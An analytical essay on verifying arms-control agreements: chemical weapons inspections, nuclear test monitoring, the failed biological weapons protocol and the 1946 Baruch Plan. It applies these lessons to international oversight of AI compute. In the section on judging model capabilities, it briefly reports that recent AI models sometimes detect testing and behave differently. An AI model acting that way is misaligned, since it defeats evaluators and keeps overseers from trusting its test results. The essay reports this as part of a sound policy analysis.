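In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile, attackers poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with the nerve agent Novichok. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not determine who had made it. Its routine inspectors had verified only what Russia declared and had not checked whether the declaration was complete. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Britain did not request a challenge inspection of the Russian laboratories it suspected.

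In October 2026 Britain made further accusations against Russia in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Britain said that Russia had also used Novichok against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020 and had very probably poisoned him with another toxin, epibatidine, in 2024. It also accused Russia of systematically using riot control agents and other toxic chemicals in Ukraine. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use riot control agents such as tear gas but forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare.

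In May 2024 the United States also accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin. Reuters' *Russia, Ukraine trade allegations of chemical weapons use at global watchdog* (2024) reported that the OPCW considered Russia's and Ukraine's accusations against each other "insufficiently substantiated". Neither country had formally requested an investigation.

Ukraine later asked the OPCW for technical assistance. According to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*, the OPCW issued three reports in 2024 and 2025 that confirmed riot control agents, mainly CS gas, in grenades and in front-line soil and plants. The Kyiv Independent's *Chemical weapons* describes how two laboratories separately tested samples from a Ukrainian trench for the November 2024 report. These findings are stronger evidence than a government's accusation, but identifying a chemical does not by itself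 show who used it. The chloropicrin claim still comes from governments, including those of Germany and the Netherlands, whose joint statement the Czech Republic (2026) cited at the OPCW.

Ukraine's consent was enough for this work because the samples were on its territory. Russia could not keep the experts out, but it argued, according to its state news agency TASS, that the OPCW's staff had no mandate for such investigations and had ignored Russian evidence against Ukraine.

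Russia has also lost its place on the Executive Council. In 2023 it received 65 votes when it needed 66, and it failed again in each of the next three years. In November 2026 it won 46 votes, while Poland received 117 and Estonia 111, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. The Russian ambassador complained in TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* that states with the same military commitments would hold more than a third of the seats. Those states have still not requested a challenge inspection of Russia, although, if he is right, they have more than enough votes to prevent the Council from stopping one.

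### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It will take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has nevertheless built most of its monitoring network, and about 300 of the 337 planned facilities (321 stations and 16 laboratories) are in operation. The stations monitor the ground, oceans and air for shock waves and sample the air for radioactive traces. They detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

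The treaty's signatories share the cost, roughly $130 million a year. The United States contributes the most, more than a fifth of the budget, although the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999. Opponents doubted that other governments could detect very small tests, and worried that the United States might one day need to test its own weapons to be sure they worked.

The nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network is easier for a great power to accept than on-site inspections. Its seismic stations record vibrations from around the world but reveal nothing about how a warhead works, and signatories receive the data even if they have not ratified the treaty. In 2001 the George W. Bush administration kept funding the network but stopped supporting preparations for on-site inspections.

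Inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot begin until the treaty is in force. Even then, at least 30 of the 51 members of the CTBTO's Executive Council would have to approve each one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it, so an accused great power would have a better chance of avoiding a nuclear test inspection than a chemical weapons inspection.

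Russia ratified the test-ban treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. It remains a signatory and said it would keep its monitoring stations running. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

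In February 2026 American officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear explosion in June 2020. China denied it, and the CTBTO said that its network had not detected an event consistent with a nuclear test explosion. The CTBTO says the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, but a much smaller explosion, or one muffled in a large underground cavity, might escape detection. Inspectors could look for evidence at the site, but neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty that would allow such inspections.

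### The biological weapons protocol

From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. States would have declared relevant laboratories and factories, admitted international staff to some of them and accepted investigations of suspected violations.

The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would do little to expose or deter violators and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The administration also feared the protocol would weaken export controls on dangerous materials. Other governments were unwilling to continue without the United States, and the negotiations collapsed.

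The American objections had some technical basis. A laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample and destroy it before inspectors arrive, and the same equipment can make both vaccines and weapons. Managed access is also harder to apply to drug companies than to chemical companies. A chemical company can let inspectors test for listed nerve agents without revealing its formulas, but a drug company's most valuable secret may be the microbe in the sample.

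The government also had its own secrets. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed classified American biodefence projects, including one that had built a small germ production plant from commercially available parts. Inspectors might have struggled to tell such work from a weapons programme. The projects may have been legal, but they gave the United States another reason to avoid inspections besides protecting trade secrets.

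### Why the outcomes differed

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value of what states would give up | Low for nuclear powers | Lower for states with long testing records | Low in British and American eyes, higher in Soviet ones |
| Secrets at risk | Moderate, and managed access protects many of them | Few from remote monitoring, more from visits to test sites | Microbes, production methods and biodefence work |
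| Industry's position | American chemical makers supported the convention | Little commercial stake | American drug makers opposed routine visits |
| Treatment of members | Same rules for all | Same rules for all | Same rules for all |
| International inspection | In operation | Monitoring only | None |

All three agreements impose the same rules on every member, so equal treatment cannot explain why the outcomes differed. It probably did help other states accept chemical inspections, since the great powers had to open their own plants too. But it also means a great power that requests a challenge inspection may have to admit one in return.

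A weapon's low military value seems to have been necessary for great powers to admit inspectors, but not sufficient. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, more than thirty years before the United States refused to let inspectors confirm that it had none. The chemical and biological cases differed more in what inspectors might have learned, and whom that would have harmed, than in military value.

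The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, so the chemical industry also stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out. The American manufacturers' association estimated that about $600 million of exports a year would be at risk. The association helped work out the inspection rules and lobbied the Senate to approve the convention. Drug companies faced no comparable loss if the biological protocol failed.

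Industry's support and the protection of secrets are hard to separate in these two cases, because companies accepted inspectors more readily when they could hide what mattered to them. The two are easier to separate in the case of the test ban, since few companies had a stake in it. The Bush administration paid for distant sensors but not for preparations to inspect test sites, which suggests that how much inspectors could see mattered even without pressure from industry. The administration's general opposition to the treaty could also explain that choice.

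## Why the 1946 plans for international ownership of atomic energy failed

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. This would have delegated much more than the later Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit plants that governments and companies continue to own. The United States, Britain and Canada had called for international control in November 1945, arguing that there was no adequate defence against the bomb and that no country could keep a monopoly of it. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out the details. Its members were the eleven states then on the Security Council, plus Canada.

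To prepare the American position, the State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official. The committee recruited five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

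### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but unanimously concluded that inspection alone could not provide security. Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what the owner of a lawful plant intended. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They would also need to know as much as the plant's engineers, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would take a job that was only policing. Inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind, and would be unable to search for factories that used principles they did not know about.

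The consultants gave most weight to national rivalry. If governments could lawfully mine uranium and make plutonium, each would build up its capacity in case of war. A government that merely suspected another of cheating would have a reason to start a secret programme.

IAEA inspections of plants that stayed under national control later tested this judgement. The agency's failure to find Iraq's enrichment programme before 1991 supports the consultants' view, but most members of the NPT have not built bombs. Inspection alone seems to have worked better than the consultants expected for states that had other reasons not to want the bomb, but the consultants were trying to restrain great powers.

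### Ownership as a warning system

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and operate the mines, the refineries and the plants that produced plutonium or enriched uranium. It would also have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Uranium was the best point of control because no chain reaction was possible without it.

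Under the Authority, a national uranium mine would be illegal whatever its purpose, and its discovery would be a "red light", whereas under inspection someone would still have to find out where the ore went. Barnard and colleagues expected this to make the remaining inspections much simpler. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to an international court, which could ask the government for access.

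Governments and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and, under licence, some power reactors. The power reactors would run on "denatured" material, which the Authority had treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. The consultants thought a country that diverted the material from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

The Authority could not have defended its plants against a great power's army. It would therefore have spread them among countries, so that if a government seized the plants on its territory, its rivals would have similar ones on theirs. In principal-agent terms, a great power could always revoke the delegation by force, but the plan was designed to keep it from gaining a lead by doing so.

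### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American plan. In his speech to the Commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) kept the Authority but weakened its claim to ownership. The Authority would have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, and its control of uranium would vary with the type of deposit.

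Baruch's main addition was punishment. The treaty would set penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

The consultants had relied on early warning, leaving other countries to respond alone or together. Baruch wanted to settle the response in advance and remove the veto over punishment. The Soviet Union had few allies on the Council, so this would have exposed it to the main risk of pooling, which is being outvoted. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". The clause probably would have added little security. Other states would still have had to be willing to fight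 a great power to punish it, and a Soviet veto could not have physically stopped the United States from acting alone.

### The Soviet counter-proposal

On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning the use, production and possession of atomic weapons. States would destroy their stocks within three months of signing, according to a same-day cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). A committee would meanwhile study methods of control and sanctions. According to a press report in *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand), each state would also have six months to pass domestic laws punishing violations. Gromyko stressed the importance of unanimity but did not explicitly discuss the veto.

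The Soviet draft treaty did not provide for international inspection, which Soviet officials came to see as a weakness. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, traces their change of position using cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, an adviser to the delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. On 7 November Molotov suggested proposing permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council's system. Stalin agreed two days later, asking only that permanent control of atomic energy be kept separate from temporary control of other arms reductions.

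The cables show that the Soviet government changed its position on inspection in the six months after Baruch's speech, although *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the making of the bomb, states that neither side budged. The Soviet government still insisted on banning the bomb first. In June 1947 it submitted a fuller plan, under which international inspectors would visit plants that remained in national hands. The American consultants had already rejected this approach, which resembled the system the IAEA later ran.

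### The problem of transition

Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but they proposed to reach it in nearly opposite orders.

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| First | A charter for the Authority, then a survey and control of uranium and thorium | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| Next | The Authority takes over dangerous plants in stages | Destruction of all bombs within three months |
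| Last | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock | A working system of control and sanctions |
| Exposed in the meantime | The Soviet Union | The United States |

Under the sequence the Americans proposed, foreign geologists would have surveyed Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would have had to give up its bomb programme while the United States still had its weapons. Acheson's committee noted that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or on any particular date. Barnard and colleagues assured American readers that the United States would be in a "favorable position" if the plan broke down during the transition, a conclusion Soviet readers could also draw. *The Manhattan Project* describes the American stockpile as shrinking after each stage of control, but in Baruch's speech the United States would dispose of its bombs only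 once the control system was in "effective operation".

The Soviet proposal would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one. The United States would still have had scientists who knew how to build more, but it would have had no atomic deterrent for at least some months. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, points out that the US army was demobilising quickly and that the United States feared Soviet troops in Europe.

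Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side gains 3 points from completing the plan, compared with having no agreement, and that the side that goes first loses 6 points if the other then walks away. It will go first only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to finish. If they instead traded concessions in six equal steps, the first side would lose only 1 point if the other quit at the first step, and a one-in-four chance that the other would finish would be enough for it to begin.

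Both the General Assembly and Baruch called for progress by stages, but some of the concessions were hard to divide or reverse. The Soviet government could not make the locations of its plants secret again once surveyors had seen them, and the United States could not take back knowledge it had shared. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might save a capable rival up to a year of a five-year effort to build a bomb.

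### The vote and the end of the talks

In September the Commission's scientists, including the Soviet member, unanimously adopted a report that found no technical reason to think effective control was impossible. The Soviet member added that most of the conclusions were hypothetical because the available information was limited. The scientists did not consider whether control was politically possible.

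The Commission decided by majority vote, so the Soviet Union could not block the American proposals there. On 20 December it accepted the principles behind them. Gromyko refused to help draft the report that followed, and the Polish delegate argued that a report was of no use until the permanent members of the Security Council agreed on the principles. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) records that the working committee could not agree on the passages that excluded the veto. The report also left the Authority's detailed powers, its finances and the transition for later study, so the majority had endorsed international control without settling the order of steps towards it.

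At the end of December the Commission approved the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In March 1947 the Council asked the Commission for a second report, but the United States and the Soviet Union came no closer to agreement. In 1948 the United States, with the support of most members, proposed suspending the Commission's work. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

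### What the Soviet record supports

The Soviet evidence best supports the explanation that the plans failed because Stalin was determined to have a bomb. He had begun a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Holloway's account for the Wilson Center concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely, but that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They also wanted to deny the United States any political advantage from its monopoly, and offering a coherent alternative helped them do so. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

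This evidence has gaps. The cables deal mainly with tactics and wording, and Gromyko was describing Stalin's intentions long afterwards. A crash programme could also have been insurance against the failure of the talks, though Stalin never slowed the programme to help them succeed.

It is harder to judge from Soviet documents whether the United States was unwilling to give up its lead in atomic weapons. Molotov publicly condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, and Gromyko recalled that Stalin did not expect Truman to give up atomic weapons. These accounts show what Soviet leaders said and believed about American intentions, but not whether they were right. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not accept any agreement to eliminate American weapons unless it guaranteed that the Soviet Union could not develop its own. He was setting a condition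 rather than refusing outright, though the United States would have had a large say in whether it had been met.

The veto probably mattered less than some American accounts suggest. Both *The Manhattan Project* and OSTI say the Soviet Union abstained because it was unwilling to give up the veto, though they note that its stated reason was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The Soviet government did care about the veto, and its own inspection proposal kept control within the Security Council's system. But dropping Baruch's clause on the veto would not have met the Soviet objection that the plan left the bomb legal. According to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, the Soviet government was still instructing its delegates in November 1948 that proposed national quotas for atomic production were useless without a ban on the weapons.

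In documents from 1946 to 1948, the Soviet Union repeatedly demanded that atomic weapons be banned before international control began. It would have made this demand whether it feared a trick or was stalling while it built a bomb, so the demand alone does not establish that the sequence of disarmament was the main obstacle. The United States could have learned more about Soviet motives by offering to stop making bombs early in the transition. It never made that offer, so the record cannot show whether the Soviet objection to the sequence was sincere.

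### Delegating when one power is ahead

The Authority was meant to protect its members by spreading dangerous plants evenly among them, but the United States would have started with all the bombs and most of the plants. So for years the Authority could not have protected the Soviet Union if the United States had changed its mind. In 1946 the United States offered to bind itself in the way Ikenberry describes, but only once the other countries had bound themselves.

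The Soviet Union could also hope to catch up. The consultants thought the American position would change profoundly within five to twenty years, and it took just over three. A country that expects to catch up soon has less reason to accept a long transition in which it is weaker. A proposal for an international AI monopoly would face the same difficulty if one country were well ahead.

The failure in 1946 is poor evidence against international ownership, because the Authority was never created. Nobody found out whether it could have recruited good scientists, detected secret mines or kept governments from seizing its plants. A single case also cannot show how much of the failure was due to the American lead rather than to Stalin's ambitions or the start of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union did reach strategic arms agreements in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal,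 but spy satellites had also improved by then, so the comparison cannot show how much the end of the American lead mattered.

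## What oversight of AI compute would have to check

Proposals for international oversight of AI focus on controlling compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems, just as the American consultants of 1946 focused on controlling uranium. Inspectors can count chips, but data and algorithms, which developers also need, are easy to copy and take up almost no space.

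*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) calls compute detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It is detectable because training a large model takes buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable because few firms make advanced chips, so governments can restrict who buys them. In 2023 the world had fewer than two dozen plants for advanced chips (below 14 nanometres), and TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated the business. It is quantifiable because the number of arithmetic operations in a training run roughly indicates what the model may be able to do. In the largest runs, that number has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

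Some governments already use this measure. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 American executive order also set reporting thresholds, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on figures that companies reported themselves, and Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States or Britain had an independent technical way to check them.

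### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a treaty covered any training run of 10²⁶ operations or more, ten times the European threshold. A chip that delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, would need:

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

That is about 32,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip, together with its share of the surrounding equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the run needs about 45 megawatts (MW).

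The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the size of large data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. The power figures below come from its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The next column gives computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same combined peak speed. The first three capacities are Epoch AI projections for dates between June and November 2026. The fourth is calculated from the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

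| Site | Power for computing | H100-equivalents | Time for the example run, using the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 820,000 | 3.5 days |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 946 MW | 1.1 million | 2.6 days |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1.0 million | 2.9 days |
| Horinger (Huawei) | Not in the ranking | About 77,000 | 38 days |

Spread over 90 days, the run would use only about 4 per cent of New Carlisle's power. In September 2024 it would have used a third of the capacity of the largest site, which had 100,000 H100-equivalents. The capacity of the largest site has since doubled about every seven months.

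Observers can therefore easily see a large site but not a run inside it. Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. For New Carlisle, that gives a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 MW, which is many times wider than the 45 MW in question. The estimates also describe how much power a site could draw, and it may draw less.

### Five separate tasks

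The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) separates three tasks: finding the chips, checking that they are not doing large-scale training, and certifying tests of the resulting models. Counting the chips and responding to a breach are also separate tasks. The table's readiness judgements come mainly from Ansari, who rated 20 methods on a scale from usable now to speculative.

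| Task | Main methods | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Trade records, a registry, spot checks | Trade records usable now, a registry after some engineering | Who owns how much compute |
| Locating sites | Satellite and heat images, electricity data, signal timing | Usable now for large sites, soon for individual chips | The position of possible military targets |
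| Confirming what a site is running | Inspections, staff interviews, network devices, power sensors, security features in chips | Inspections and interviews usable now, most technical methods need research | Models, training data and code |
| Judging a model's capabilities | Tests of dangerous abilities | In use, with doubtful reliability | The model and the test questions |
| Responding to a breach | Requests for explanation, sanctions, export controls, remote shut-off | Remote shut-off needs research, the rest usable now | The intelligence behind an accusation |

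*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a scheme is only about as strong as its weakest task, because a state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. The agreement in the earlier example needed a 0.67 chance of detection. If inspectors had a 0.9 chance of finding a secret site but only a 0.5 chance of noticing a forbidden run at a known site, the agreement would fail.

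Baker and colleagues' remedy is to cover each task several times. They describe six "layers": security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Two independent checks that each detect a violation half the time would together detect it 75 per cent of the time, which is enough in the example. The second check adds much less if both rely on the same equipment or informants.

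### Counting chips and finding sites

A registry would give each advanced chip an identity and track it from the factory to its destruction, as nuclear accountants track uranium. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 32,000 of a million registered chips had gone missing, a check of 100 would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. This method covers only registered chips, so registration has to begin at the factories. Chips sold before the registry started would need a separate search.

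A chip could also help show where it is. Trusted servers at known locations would send it a coded question and time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million in total over several years.

Finding whole sites depends on national technical means and public records, which work best on the largest buildings. Epoch AI's database covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing power, about 350 times as much as the example run would use. But it normally leaves out American sites planned for less than about 100 megawatts, and a site built only for the example run would be less than half that size.

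Baker and colleagues think declaring who owns compute would expose much less than declaring how it is used. They acknowledge that an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Both countries had weapons that could survive an attack, however, and a data centre cannot easily move or hide. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues for rivals to deter each other by threatening AI infrastructure. A government that took such threats seriously would have a stronger reason to keep its sites secret, much as Iran objects to inspections while it expects more bombing.

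### Confirming what a site is running

The owner of a site would have to declare what its chips did, and inspectors would have to check the declaration without learning how to copy the model. A full declaration includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its training data and its code, which are the most valuable secrets an AI company has. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way to check them that works roughly as follows:

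1. As the chips work, their own security features or devices in the network produce a "commitment" to the data involved. This is a short string that does not reveal the data but would no longer match if someone changed it.
2. The owner later sends the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected, and where neither can read what the other puts in.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitment and test whether the work followed the rules.
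4. Inspectors receive only the result.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests checking a random sample of the records to keep the cost down. The scheme has the same purpose as the information barrier for plutonium and the same difficulty of getting both sides to trust the equipment.

Network devices may be easier to trust than new features inside chips. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the full structure of a leading-edge chip without destroying it, and its makers guard the design closely. A network device can use older manufacturing methods that both sides could supervise. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) suggest in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that rivals might cooperate on research into such equipment, but they warn that a partner could plant a hidden weakness in anything the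 two sides develop together.

Power sensors offer a cruder check. Inspectors would use the readings to estimate how much computing a site did, then subtract what its owner declared, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. As at large nuclear plants, a small percentage error at a large site would be a large absolute amount. A site with a million H100-equivalents, working at the example's speed for 90 days, performs about 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations. A 5 per cent error in the estimate would be 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the whole example run.

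Software can also classify jobs by their use of power and network capacity. Ansari reports that such classifiers recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested them against an owner who wants to mislead them. False alarms could be a problem even with honest owners. If a classifier wrongly flagged one lawful job in twenty, a site that ran 1,000 such jobs would face 50 false alarms.

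Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and staff may know things that sensors don't record. Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of these methods unclear, because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. Engineers would presumably disclose less if their government could punish them for talking to foreigners.

### How soon the methods could work

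Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on the computations inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They think governments might design and install network devices in as little as several months. Ansari is less optimistic about new features in chips. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. He finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature.

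The two estimates are compatible because Harack and colleagues rely on existing chip features and external devices to avoid that wait. Their timetable still depends on equipment that nobody has deployed at this scale, and they acknowledge open questions about its difficulty and cost. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect skilled states to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

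*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) is similarly cautious. It divides verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and treats the three as complementary. It says that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will require more testing and the involvement of governments and companies.

Ansari argues that the equipment only has to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, rather than make it impossible.

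### Judging a model's capabilities

The number of operations in a training run is a poor measure of what the model can do. A treaty might therefore require developers to test, for example, whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and to reduce that risk before releasing the model widely. Inspectors would have to confirm that the tested model was the one in use, which the methods above could help with, and then interpret the results.

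The second step requires unusually capable inspectors. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate the system. Recent models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, and Rost argues that full access to their weights and training records does not solve this. Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but it provides weaker evidence that a model is safe.

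Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep part of their tests secret, because a developer that knows the questions can prepare its model for them. The questions may also be dangerous to share, since a good test of knowledge about weapons can contain sensitive information. But the developer has to trust that a secret test won't be used to steal its model. Limiting the output to a pass or a fail reduces that risk. The UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools, but testing a willing company's model is much easier than testing a hostile state's.

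### Responding to a breach

Most evidence of a violation would be ambiguous at first. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors start by asking for an explanation, then investigate further, and only later demand a temporary pause at the site or impose partial penalties. Inspectors would also have to work out whether the customer, the data centre's owner or the government was responsible. The options for responding to a serious violation include sanctions, export controls, abandoning the limits in return, and even an attack.

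Some proposals would build enforcement into the chips, which would stop or slow down unless an authority regularly renewed a coded licence. Ansari considers this technically possible after more research but politically speculative, because whoever controlled the licences could switch off another country's data centres. Proposals to divide that control among several governments are still at an early stage.

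In either case, inspectors would have little time. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of plutonium within a month, but Colossus 2 could complete the example run in less than three days. Inspectors who visited monthly could establish that a violation had taken place but could not prevent it. To stop a run, a treaty would have to require continuous monitoring or advance approval.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

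The comparison is strongest for chips because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few complex plants, and a dangerous project needs them in quantity. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI development on thousands of chips would be no greater than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation includes developing affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and setting up an incomplete system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly when governments become willing. The IAEA started this way, inspecting plants several years before the NPT took effect.

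The nuclear comparison fails once training ends. If someone steals a kilogram of plutonium, the owner's accounts may reveal the loss, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Running a copy also takes far fewer chips than training the model did, and Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even in small-scale use. Oversight of compute is therefore best suited to the period before a model exists, and has to rely on the owner's security afterwards.

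Nuclear inspectors also work with a stable threshold, since the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mostly on physics. The compute needed for a given AI capability falls as developers find more efficient methods. If it halved every year, for example, then after three years a model as capable as the one in the example would need 4,000 chips for 90 days and less than 6 MW. To keep covering such models, the treaty would have to lower its threshold to an eighth of the original and inspect many more sites. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be more practical to watch only projects that use hundreds of thousands of chips, but this would exclude the example run from the start.

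Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, lists other differences: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree about the risks in a way they did not about the bomb. A government can close a suspicious enrichment plant with little disruption to anyone else, but closing a suspicious data centre could interrupt services that hospitals and banks use. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows which methods of nuclear oversight would not work for AI.

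Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a particular level of capability out of reach indefinitely. They think the purpose of oversight is to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities spread. Rules on making chips could give governments more time to do this, but at a high cost. Ansari warns that the opportunity to introduce hardware controls is temporary, because such controls depend on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips.

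## Whether oversight of AI compute would need a multilateral body

Chip registries, data-centre inspections and network devices could serve much the same purpose whether an international agency, two rival governments or a neutral country ran them. In *International AI Institutions* (2023), Maas and Villalobos review 49 proposals for new AI bodies, from scientific panels to joint laboratories. They point out that governments could also regulate at home, rely on export controls or extend existing organisations. In their view, people who model proposals on organisations founded decades ago often underestimate how much governments now prefer to adapt existing institutions and sign non-binding agreements.

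Emery-Xu and colleagues see four arrangements that might restrain states' military sectors: a non-proliferation club, verified limits on everyone's AI development, an international monopoly, and dominance by a single power. They think it is too soon to tell which of the first three is most feasible.

### An inspecting agency on the IAEA model

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would supervise national regulators. Each government would make its companies report large training runs, assess their risks and accept audits of their data centres. The agency would harmonise these rules, monitor whether governments applied them and eventually try out its own inspections. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share the benefits of AI. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, only countries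 that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.

The agency would have few companies to watch. Belfield expects the rules to concern the five to ten largest companies, because no others could afford the biggest training runs. He also finds the AI chip supply chain more concentrated than its nuclear equivalent. Each dual-use good that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. One agency could give every government the same evidence about all these companies, the benefit Abbott and Snidal call centralisation.

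Access to chips would be a weak incentive for the United States, whose companies design many of them. It might attract China more. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that Chinese developers have kept up only with American help. But to offer China that access, the United States would have to let its main rival buy chips whose sale it now restricts.

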